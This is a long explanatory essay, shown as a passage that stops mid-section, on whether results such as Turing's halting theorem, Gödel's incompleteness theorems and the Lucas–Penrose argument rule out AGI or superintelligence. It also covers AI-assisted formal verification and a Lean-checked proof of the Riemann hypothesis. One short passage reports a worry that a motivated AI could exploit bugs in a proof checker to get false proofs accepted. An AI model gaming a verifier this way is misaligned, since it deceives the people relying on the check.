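# Can mathematics rule out superintelligence? Impossibility proofs and the practical power of AI

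## What an impossibility proof would have to show

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. The long dispute over whether anyone can build either is mostly about engineering questions, such as how much computing power it would take and which designs would work. A smaller group of writers argues that the engineering is irrelevant because mathematics or the theory of computation already shows that superintelligence, or even AGI, is impossible in the way that a largest prime number is impossible.

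An argument of this kind is an impossibility proof: a deduction, from stated definitions and assumptions, that no system of a given kind can do a given thing. Mathematics contains many sound ones. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved the most famous of them in the 1930s, about truths that formal systems cannot prove and questions that no program can answer in every case. Hardly anyone disputes these theorems. The quarrel is over what follows from them for machines and people, and writers on the subject often run three different conclusions together:

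- No machine can be unlimited, in the sense of solving every problem or predicting everything.
- No machine can far exceed human beings.
- No machine can gain a strategic advantage, meaning a lead over rivals large enough to change who prevails in a conflict, a market or politics.

No machine can be unlimited, but neither of the other two statements follows from that. For example, no vehicle can exceed the speed of light, which is exactly defined and is about 300 million metres per second. A top sprinter reaches about 12 metres per second. The limit doesn't prove that no vehicle can outrun a person, because it leaves room for vehicles about 25 million times as fast as the sprinter.

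For a task *t*, let *h*(*t*) be the best human performance, *m*(*t*) the machine's performance, and *b*(*t*) the best performance any system could achieve. A typical impossibility proof shows that *b*(*t*) is less than perfect for at least one task. Superintelligence requires *m*(*t*) to be well above *h*(*t*) for most tasks. The machine's lead, *m*(*t*) − *h*(*t*), can be as large as *b*(*t*) − *h*(*t*), so a limit counts against superintelligence only if it puts *b*(*t*) close to *h*(*t*) across most fields.

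Strategic advantage is a further step away, because it depends on rivals and resources as well as ability. A machine that was superhuman at codebreaking might gain such an advantage even if it were mediocre at everything else, and a superintelligence might fail to gain one against an equally capable opponent.

Published arguments that slide from one conclusion to another are easy to find. In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, LaForte defines superintelligence as knowing everything at once and doubts that it is possible because infinite knowledge would need infinite computation. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a far more developed case. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they argue from mathematical limits on computers both that AGI is impossible and that AI will never become uncontrollable.

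### Superintelligence and competence at everything

LaForte's reading of the word differs from the usual one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he meant this to cover social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not single intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

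Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is demanding, and a program that only plays chess falls far short of it. But the definition compares a machine with people and requires it to surpass them in "practically every" field, not all of them, so a machine could fail at infinitely many problems and still qualify.

Other definitions do require competence at everything, or at everything computable. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the current definitions of AGI by scope, from "anything" to "anything humans can do that is important". They reject the widest as infeasible, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no learning method beats any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over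 infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

Goldfeder and three colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, firmly deny that any machine can be fully general, but they also think, without contradiction, that machines can become broadly superhuman. They propose that the field should aim for machines that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do what humans can't. They argue that people are specialists too, and perform poorly outside the tasks for which evolution shaped them.

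In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis agreed with LeCun that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are still "extremely general" because in principle they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The two men disagree about whether to call human intelligence general, but neither thinks human ability is an upper limit.

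Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the idea of "a machine that can solve any problem" faces a dilemma. If the set of problems is unrestricted, it includes some that no algorithm can solve, so the machine is impossible. If someone narrows the set until success becomes possible, the claim depends entirely on which problems were chosen, and the word "any" adds nothing. Majumdar explicitly says that this is not an argument against progress in AI.

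### The terms of the dispute

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement, such as the rules of long division. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however long it runs, answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. An algorithm can still answer an undecidable problem correctly for many inputs. For many programs it is obvious whether they stop, and the essay *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that a checker allowed to answer "don't know" can settle many cases, and that programmers can keep building better checkers. A machine trying to improve itself would need such answers only about the programs it was working on.

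An intractable problem can be solved in principle, but the time or memory required grows too fast with the size of the input. Opening a lock with 100 on-off switches can take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts if a wrong attempt reveals nothing about the right combination, or about forty trillion years at a billion attempts a second. The worst case is the hardest input of a given size, and the inputs that arise in practice may be easier. For the lock, the worst case is the combination a burglar tries last, but if the owner leaves every switch off, the burglar may open it on the first attempt.

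A lower bound is a proof that every method for a problem needs at least a certain amount of some resource. Finding the tallest of *n* people by comparing two at a time takes at least *n* − 1 comparisons, because everyone except the tallest must lose at least one comparison. No machine, however clever, can use less than a lower bound requires, but mathematicians have found strong lower bounds for only a few kinds of task.

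Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible, the quantity *b*(*t*) − *h*(*t*) above. Noughts and crosses has none, since a careful child can play it perfectly. There is plenty in chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the strongest human player in history, yet Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does.

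### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

Max Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier" is a good example because the argument depends heavily on a definition that he states openly. He announced it in May 2025 with *The Infinite Choice Barrier* (2025) and has since extended it in a series of papers, which he published himself on an online philosophy archive.

Schlereth defines AGI as an algorithmic system that can perform all cognitive tasks at or above human level, which he also describes as "universal cognitive competence". His central theorem concerns an infinite set *X* of decision problems. For each problem *x*, let Φ(*x*) be the best answer and π(*x*) the answer that the algorithm π gives, and let a loss function measure how far apart they are. The claim is that for any tolerance ε > 0 there is some *x* in *X* with

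Loss(π(*x*), Φ(*x*)) ≥ ε.

However much error one is willing to put up with, then, every algorithm errs by at least that much somewhere.

Schlereth's proof uses Rice's theorem of 1953, which generalises Turing's result. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Staying within ε of the best answer on all of *X* looks like such a property, so no algorithm can test for it in general. Schlereth infers from this that no algorithm has it.

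The inference fails because Rice's theorem limits what anyone can find out by inspecting arbitrary programs, not what programs can do. No algorithm can pick out, from all possible programs, exactly those that add two numbers correctly, yet every pocket calculator contains one that does. There are also doubts about other uses of the theorem. Fox (2024), a physicist who re-examined a 2021 proof about the behaviour of intelligent machines, found that one cannot in general use Rice's theorem to determine whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

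Even if someone repaired the proof, most of its conclusion would still come from its definition of AGI. That definition requires success at *all* tasks in an infinite set, so a single failure disqualifies a machine. Schlereth also defines AGI by human-level performance, but the theorem compares the machine with Φ(*x*), the best possible answer, and never with human answers. He lists an uncountably infinite space of problems among the conditions for the barrier. But only countably many problems can be written down, in any language, so nearly all the problems in such a space could never be posed to a machine or a person.

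The supporting arguments have similar problems. One is that a system with a fixed set of symbols cannot form a concept that needs a symbol outside that set, so a machine trained on Newton's physics could never arrive at relative time. But Einstein described relativity in ordinary German and mostly existing mathematics; the new idea lay in how he combined existing symbols. Another argument concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are so common that no average exists. Schlereth argues that entropy (a measure of uncertainty) diverges for these distributions and inference fails. But the Cauchy distribution, the textbook example of a distribution without an average, has finite entropy, and the median of a large sample estimates its centre quite well.

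Most critics begin with the simpler observation that humans fail the same standard. Schlereth, posting as ICBTheory, presented his third paper on the forum Hacker News in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*. One commenter replied that people have never shown near-optimal decisions on an infinite number of tasks, since they do not perform that many. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego make a similar argument in a comment for *Nature*, and also argue that current language models already amount to AGI. Chen told the university's Erika Johnson that it is a "common misconception" to think AGI must know everything and solve every problem, when no individual human can.

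In an earlier discussion on the site frontpage, a reader asked Schlereth how people differ from machines. He replied that by "artificial" he means algorithmic, formal and symbol-bound, and that with humans "there seems to be more than that". The case against AGI then depends on the claim that human thinking is not algorithmic, which the theorem does not support. Better formal work would not support it either. In 2026 Schlereth released a version for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Such a program can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but readers still have to judge whether the definitions describe intelligence.

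### Four questions for any proof

Schlereth's theorem is one of many impossibility results. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty and sort them into five groups by mechanism. Limits on deduction include the results of Gödel and Turing. Limits on induction arise because a finite body of data fits many hypotheses, and limits of indistinguishability arise because different causes can produce identical data. The fourth group is trade-offs, such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions together, and the fifth is intractability. Some of the entries are settled theorems, but Brcic and Yampolskiy mark others as unproved, find that certain theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions, and describe the proofs of three new results of their own as sketches.

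Nothing in the list establishes a limit on machine ability anywhere near the human level. Several entries instead assume a superintelligence and argue that people could not reliably predict, contain or control it.

With so mixed a collection it helps to put the same questions to each proof:

1. What does its author mean by intelligence?
2. Does the limit concern every possible input, or the inputs that matter?
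3. Does the same limit hold for people?
4. Does it cap the size of a machine's lead?

A definition can settle the outcome in advance, as Schlereth's does. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that another proof, that superhuman AI is unpredictable, depends on a definition of superhuman intelligence that nobody has stated. They add that the proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, and ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

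Majumdar explains most clearly why the choice of inputs matters. Under a worst-case standard, a system's score over a family of tasks is its lowest score on any one of them. Adding a single task designed to defeat the system therefore lowers the score to whatever it gets on that task, no matter how well it does on the rest. The alternative is to average the scores, weighting each task by how often it arises. Averages suit most questions about usefulness, but the worst case is appropriate when an opponent chooses the input, as in computer security. For that reason, Brcic and Yampolskiy model safety as a game against an ideal adversary.

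Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, so it matters whether a limit also applies to them. Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss a proof that humanity cannot remain safely in control of a superior intelligence, which works by constructing a self-referential order in the style of Gödel. They point out that the same proof covers any sufficiently complex agent under explicit orders, including humans, and even a person's attempt at self-control. Yet employers direct staff, and most people have some control over their own behavior. The proof rules out perfect control in both cases but doesn't establish how much imperfect control is possible.

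Nearly all these proofs leave open how far machines could surpass people. Most contain no term for human performance, so they cannot bound the gap. A proof against superintelligence would have to establish a level of performance that no possible machine could exceed, across most of the fields that matter, and then show that the best people are already close to it. This is easy for noughts and crosses, but nobody has done it for science, programming, strategy or persuasion. Even where human answers are already the best possible, a machine might produce them a thousand times faster, and a limit on the quality of answers would not rule out that advantage.

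### Supersized machines

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) parodies this literature with seven arguments that machines will never be larger than people. One is that the phrase "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because nobody has said whether largeness is height, weight, volume or some combination of them. The prediction that machines will exceed that level is therefore not well formed.

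A crane is taller, heavier and bulkier than any person, however we define human size. A threshold can be very vague even when something is far beyond it on every reasonable measure, and the same applies to intelligence. Majumdar holds that "human-level intelligence" picks out no mathematical property, because people vary and there is no agreed set of tasks or resources on which to compare them. That may well be right, but it would not follow that machines cannot surpass us, and Majumdar does not infer that they can't.

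The parody therefore also provides a test, which is to replace intelligence with size, speed or strength and check whether the reasoning still works. Schlereth's argument still works when it is about size. No crane is larger than everything in an infinite collection of ever larger objects, so by the same reasoning no crane is larger than a man. Gwern (2024), in *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers*, had a language model extend the joke to sixteen kinds of argument that no machine will ever truly solve the cube faster than a person, although machines had been doing so for years. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion after the substitution, the form of the argument is flawed. An argument that no longer works after the substitution may depend on something specific to minds or computation, and needs an answer on its own terms.

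## Turing and Gödel: unsolvable problems and unprovable truths

The most popular impossibility argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program. An AGI would still be a computer, so the same restriction applies to it, and no amount of processing power will enable it to solve every problem. The French science site Futura published this argument under a headline about why AI will never surpass us, and InternetUA published it in Ukrainian in September 2026 as *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"). InternetUA concludes that the argument refutes the "technological singularity" of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, in which self-teaching machines end up solving everything.

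Much of this is correct. Turing's theorem does apply to any AI that runs on a computer, and InternetUA fairly concludes that more computing power gives us faster tools but not an all-knowing mind. But Futura's headline is about surpassing people, and the argument never compares machines with people. Kurzweil's singularity also doesn't require a machine that solves everything. He predicts technological change fast enough to transform human life, and a machine that can't solve many problems might still bring that about.

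### The halting problem

A program is text, so it can take another program, or even a copy of itself, as input. A program that counts upwards from 1 until it passes 100 soon stops, while one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem asks, for a given program *P* and input *x*, whether *P* eventually stops when run on *x*. Running *P* settles the question if it stops, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop later or run forever.

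Suppose that someone has written a tester *H* that always answers this question, and always correctly. The usual modern form of Turing's proof uses *H* to build a program that does the opposite of what *H* predicts:

1. Write a program *D* that takes the text of any program *P* and asks *H* whether *P* halts when given its own text as input.
2. If *H* answers "halts", *D* enters an endless loop. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops at once.
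3. Run *D* on its own text, so that *D* asks *H* whether *D* halts on that very input.
4. If *H* answers "halts", *D* loops forever and *H* is wrong. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* stops and *H* is wrong again.

Since *H* was supposed to always be right, no such tester exists. The proof assumes only that *H* is a program, so it covers testers of any size and sophistication, including a superintelligence that runs on a computer. The security company Pentera (2026) points out that the same "diagonal" argument appears in Georg Cantor's proof that the real numbers are uncountable, in Russell's paradox and in Gödel's theorems.

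*D* is a counterexample only to the tester inside it. Another tester may be right about *D*, but it will fail on some other program. Any single halting question is answered correctly by one of two trivial programs, one that prints "halts" and one that prints "runs forever". But no algorithm can correctly answer all of the infinitely many halting questions.

The same trick works on people. A lamp with a microphone could be built to turn on when someone says "dark" and off when someone says "lit". Nobody, however intelligent, could correctly predict the lamp's next state aloud within the microphone's range, though an onlooker whispering out of range could easily do so. This gives little reason to think that human intelligence has a low limit.

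Nor has anyone shown that people can answer every halting question. Some famous problems in mathematics are halting questions in disguise. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, is equivalent to an elementary inequality. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true exactly if

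σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + exp(*H*ₙ) ln(*H*ₙ)

for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards. A short program can test each *n* in turn and stop at the first failure. Anyone who knew whether that program halts would know whether the hypothesis is true, and for a long time nobody did.

### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, on which Schlereth relied, extends Turing's result from halting to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what they compute, not how they are written. Examples include "adds two numbers correctly" and "never outputs a negative number". The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is under a thousand lines long, which anyone can check by counting the lines.

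The proof turns a checker for the property into a test for halting. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program adds correctly. Take a program *P* and an input *x*, and write a new program *Q* that receives two numbers, runs *P* on *x*, discards the result and prints the sum of the two numbers. *Q* adds correctly if *P* halts on *x*, and otherwise never prints anything. So by running the checker on *Q*, we could decide whether *P* halts on *x*, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in every case. A similar construction works for any other property the theorem covers.

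InternetUA concludes that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safe behaviour in all conditions. This is true if the checker must give a verdict on every possible AI, but a developer needs a guarantee for only one system and can choose which system to build. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a guarantee, although nobody has yet written a definition of "safe behaviour" precise enough to prove for something like a language model. Limits on checking AIs also don't restrict how capable AIs can be.

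### Proofs about ordinary programs

One way to work within the limits these theorems set is to use checkers that may return "don't know". Another is to use a programming language that forbids open-ended loops, so that every program in it stops, although some computations can't be expressed in it. A third is for the programmer to supply a proof with the program, so that a checker only has to confirm each step, a mechanical job that always ends. As Pentera remarks, the mathematics is "about the universal case, not the typical case".

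Supplying a proof in this way is called formal verification, and until recently it took too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a program that translates the language C into machine instructions, among its first major successes, in 2005. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had the AI model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software random inputs to find crashes.

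Claude turned the existing crash tests into precise mathematical statements and proved them about the compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the code exits normally, with no crash or memory error, for every input under 64 megabytes. A program that exits normally has halted, so the proofs answer the kind of question Turing asked. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that they run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured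 documents, let certain inputs overrun the memory set aside for them.

Turing's theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, and in principle one could watch to see which happens. This is impractical as a way to check a program on every input, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 different inputs of up to 64 megabytes, too many to test. A proof avoids the testing by covering every input with one chain of reasoning, much as a schoolchild can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without trying every pair.

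Such proofs are possible because people write programs for a purpose and usually have reasons to think they will work. Claude's task was to find those reasons and make them exact. When the reasons were wrong because the code had a bug, Claude could sometimes fix the code and write a proof for the fixed version. This method doesn't work on the program *D*, but people don't put *D* in software libraries.

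The 123 libraries don't show that Claude could do this for most software. OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand projects. The proofs apply to 239 chosen entry points and assume a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system. A program can also exit normally after computing the wrong answer. But Turing's theorem imposes none of these restrictions, and more work could relax them.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

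*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* presents work of this kind as progress toward David Hilbert's dream. In the 1920s Hilbert hoped to base all of mathematics on a single set of axioms and to prove, by elementary means, that they would never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that nobody could do this in full.

A formal system consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all defined precisely enough that an algorithm can check whether a text is a valid proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Let *F* be any consistent formal system that includes elementary arithmetic. In their modern form, Gödel's theorems are as follows.

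- **First theorem.** There is a sentence of arithmetic that *F* can neither prove nor disprove.
- **Second theorem.** *F* cannot prove the sentence of arithmetic that expresses *F*'s own consistency.

Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that facts about proofs became facts about numbers. He then constructed a sentence *G* that is true if and only if *F* contains no proof of *G*. If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove by calculation that this proof exists, and therefore that *G* is false, which would make *F* inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

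The second theorem follows because the argument above, from "*F* is consistent" to "*G* is true", is elementary enough for *F* to reproduce. If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which it can't.

Turing's result also shows why every formal system that proves only true statements leaves some truths unproved. Suppose that such a system, *F*, settled every halting question. To find out whether a program halts, one could generate all the proofs in *F*, one after another, until a proof of "it halts" or "it runs forever" appeared. That procedure would be the tester *H*, which doesn't exist. So *F* must leave at least one halting question open.

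Both theorems concern one system at a time. If we add to *F* the axiom that *F* is consistent, the enlarged system can prove *G* in a few lines, although it has an unprovable sentence of its own. A machine that uses the larger system can therefore prove a sentence that a machine limited to *F* can't. The theorems also limit what people can prove on paper. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets. A human mathematician who starts from those axioms is no more able to settle it than a machine is.

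Pentera infers from the theorems that it is mathematically impossible for a model to audit itself, prove its own consistency and report when it is wrong. This is true of a perfect audit, but a program can still catch many of its own mistakes. A system's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted the system anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every sentence in its language, including the one that expresses its consistency.

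### The Lucas argument

If every formal system misses some truth that a person can recognise, perhaps the human mind isn't a formal system, and no computer can match it. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas made this case in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). In outline:

1. Suppose that some machine is an exact model of my mind, at least where arithmetic is concerned.
2. A machine follows fixed rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it can prove are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
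3. *F* is consistent and includes elementary arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's first theorem, the machine cannot prove the sentence *G* for *F*.
5. I can see that *G* is true.
6. So the machine is not an exact model of my mind, and the same goes for every other machine.

The main objection is to step 5. Hilary Putnam had already raised it in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. I can prove only that *if F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that too. To prove *G* itself, I must also prove that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to be the complete rulebook of a human mathematical mind and might fill millions of pages, and no one knows how to show that such a rulebook is free of contradictions.

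Experts have wrongly believed much smaller systems to be consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. W. V. Quine published a system of logic in 1940 that also turned out to be inconsistent.

Lucas answered that the burden lies on his opponent, because anyone who proposes *F* as a model of the mind has to claim that *F* is consistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, even 0 = 1, and no sane person believes everything. But *F* might be consistent without anyone being able to establish that it is. In that case the mind could be a machine, *G* would be true, and neither the machine nor the person it models could prove *G*. Lucas needs to know that *F* is consistent, and his opponent's claim that it is doesn't give him that knowledge.

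The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas's argument with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but other people can assert it consistently and see that it is true. This is no reason to think that they are more intelligent than Lucas was.

### Penrose's version

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave it a more careful form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He replaced formal systems with the halting problem:

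1. Suppose that an algorithm *A* captures all the reliable methods by which mathematicians establish that a program will never stop. Given a program *P* and an input *x*, *A* stops only after establishing that *P* runs forever on *x*. If it can't establish this, *A* itself may run forever.
2. We know that *A* is sound, meaning that it never stops when it shouldn't.
3. Let *K* be the program that takes the text of any program *P* and runs *A* on the question of whether *P* runs forever on its own text.
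4. Run *K* on its own text. If *A* stops, then *K* stops too, because *K* is just running *A*. But *A* stops only if *K* runs forever. Since *A* is sound, it never stops, and so neither does *K*.
5. We have just established that *K* runs forever on its own text, and *A* cannot establish it.
6. So *A* does not capture all our reliable methods.

Each step follows, but the argument, like Lucas's, depends heavily on what we are supposed to know, here in step 2. Penrose has shown only that mathematicians don't use an algorithm that they can *know* to be sound. The mind could still be a computer if its algorithm were sound but we couldn't tell, or if the algorithm sometimes made mistakes. Penrose considers both possibilities implausible and looks for a process in the physics of the brain that no computer could simulate.

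The possibility of mistakes deserves more weight than he gives it. Turing remarked in 1947 that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent, and that the theorems don't establish how much intelligence a machine might display if we don't expect it to be infallible. Today's language models produce false statements, detect some of them and try again, as mathematicians do.

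*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which doesn't require anyone to examine *F*. Suppose I am *F*. I trust my own methods, so I conclude that *F* is sound. Then *F* together with the statement "I am *F*" is also sound, so the Gödel sentence of this larger system must be true. But the larger system can't prove that sentence, even though I have just derived it from the same assumptions. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the assumption that I know my own methods are sound. That assumption alone leads to a contradiction for anyone who can reason about arithmetic and about their own beliefs, whether or not they are a computer.

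Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) argue in *Are people smarter than machines?* that the question of whether a machine can emulate human abilities isn't well defined, which would undermine the first step of both arguments. Mathematicians die, change their minds and disagree with one another, so it is hard to say which infinite set of statements *F* or *A* is meant to reproduce.

Even if Lucas and Penrose are right that for every machine there is a mathematical truth that it cannot establish and a person can, a machine could still far exceed people in physics, programming, medicine and nearly all of mathematics. Superintelligence requires superiority in nearly every field, and recognising one's own Gödel sentence is a very narrow task. The argument would rule out superintelligence only if most other intellectual work depended on the same non-computational ability. Penrose does believe that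 human understanding in general is non-computational, as Landgrebe and Smith do for other reasons, but Gödel's theorems don't show this.

### Gödel's either-or

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that the human mind can never solve by any method, or both. These would be problems about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations, a familiar subject in mathematics.

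If no machine can generate exactly the set of mathematical truths that people could ever prove, the first option holds. If some machine can, that set is the output of a formal system, and by the first incompleteness theorem there are truths of arithmetic outside it, which people can never prove. Gödel leaned towards the first option because he found it hard to believe that people could pose questions that human reason could never answer, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

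The second option sets a limit on people, so it gives no reason to think machines can't surpass them. The first option, that the mind surpasses every machine, concerns what each could prove in principle, with unlimited time and paper. Mathematicians have careers of perhaps fifty years, so a mind could surpass every machine in Gödel's sense and still do worse than some machine on every problem that anyone attempts this century.

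### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had been unable to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. In its usual form it concerns the zeta function, which is defined by the sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … where that sum converges, and can be extended to every complex number *s* except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

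The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a more approachable version of the hypothesis in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In this version, the number of primes up to *n* is very close to what we would expect if each number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, with an error not much larger than √*n*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The standard estimate misses that figure by about 38,000, which is well below the square root of a trillion, a million.

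On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He released it as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. There was no ordinary paper, and a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the code is probably longer than all the Lean that people have ever written. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about twenty months.

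Nobody had to read the proof to find out whether it was right. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this arrangement suits language models because it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense", since the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes them try again. Aaronson was a little more wary on the day of the announcement, because bugs in Lean's core had in the past allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a flaw. But he saw no sign of that here and bet that the proof would stand. Several AI results had needed a retraction, but none that came with a Lean certificate.

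The confirmation came a day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, but only "relative to set theory". That qualification reflects Gödel's second theorem, which implies that if Lean's logic is consistent, no proof within it can establish its consistency, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to trust further assumptions.

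Until that week, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis was one of Gödel's unprovable truths. It turned out to follow from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, though they had failed to find a proof in 167 years. We now know that Lagarias's program never halts. Incompleteness guarantees that any given set of axioms leaves some truths unprovable, but it doesn't imply that people have found most of what those axioms can prove. In this case there was a lot of room to improve on what people had proved, and a machine helped to find the proof.

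It is less clear how much credit Claude deserves. Alpöge guided the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where two ideas might be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic described in August, Claude could not resolve the hypothesis and produced a related result instead. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates nevertheless expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics.

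The proof came from an expert working with a machine, so on its own it doesn't show what either could have done without the other. The 377 results that OpenAI published in October support Yates better. Most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided the machine for months, according to a *Quanta* report cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Torres also notes that a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

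None of this refutes Lucas or Penrose. They argued that any given machine must miss some truth that a person can recognise. The Riemann hypothesis was never a candidate, because it has a proof in a formal system, and a machine that generated every possible Lean text in order of length would eventually have reached one, though only after an impractically long time. Neither man denied that machines can prove theorems of this kind. Penrose could add that checking a proof isn't the same as understanding it, and Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to distil the ideas in this one and reconstruct them for themselves. Penrose could also attribute the decisive insights to Alpöge. The reasons for rejecting the Lucas–Penrose argument are the ones that Putnam, Chalmers and others gave long before Claude existed.

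## Proofs that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data

Language models such as Claude learn their abilities, including mathematics, from data. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a very large collection of examples. Turing's and Gödel's theorems don't rule out such machines, but there might still be a limit on what anyone can learn from data. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they invoke, and finds that surprisingly many are claims about learning. According to these objections, a computer could do the task and a neural network could represent the solution, but no feasible amount of data would lead the network to it. Most of these objections are informal, but a few rest on theorems.

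### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learning methods perform equally well on average on cases they haven't seen, if every possible problem counts equally. Goldfeder and colleagues cite this "no free lunch" theorem against fully general machines.

The smallest interesting example has four inputs, the pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11. A yes-or-no function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. A learner sees the values at 00, 01 and 10 and has to guess the value at 11.

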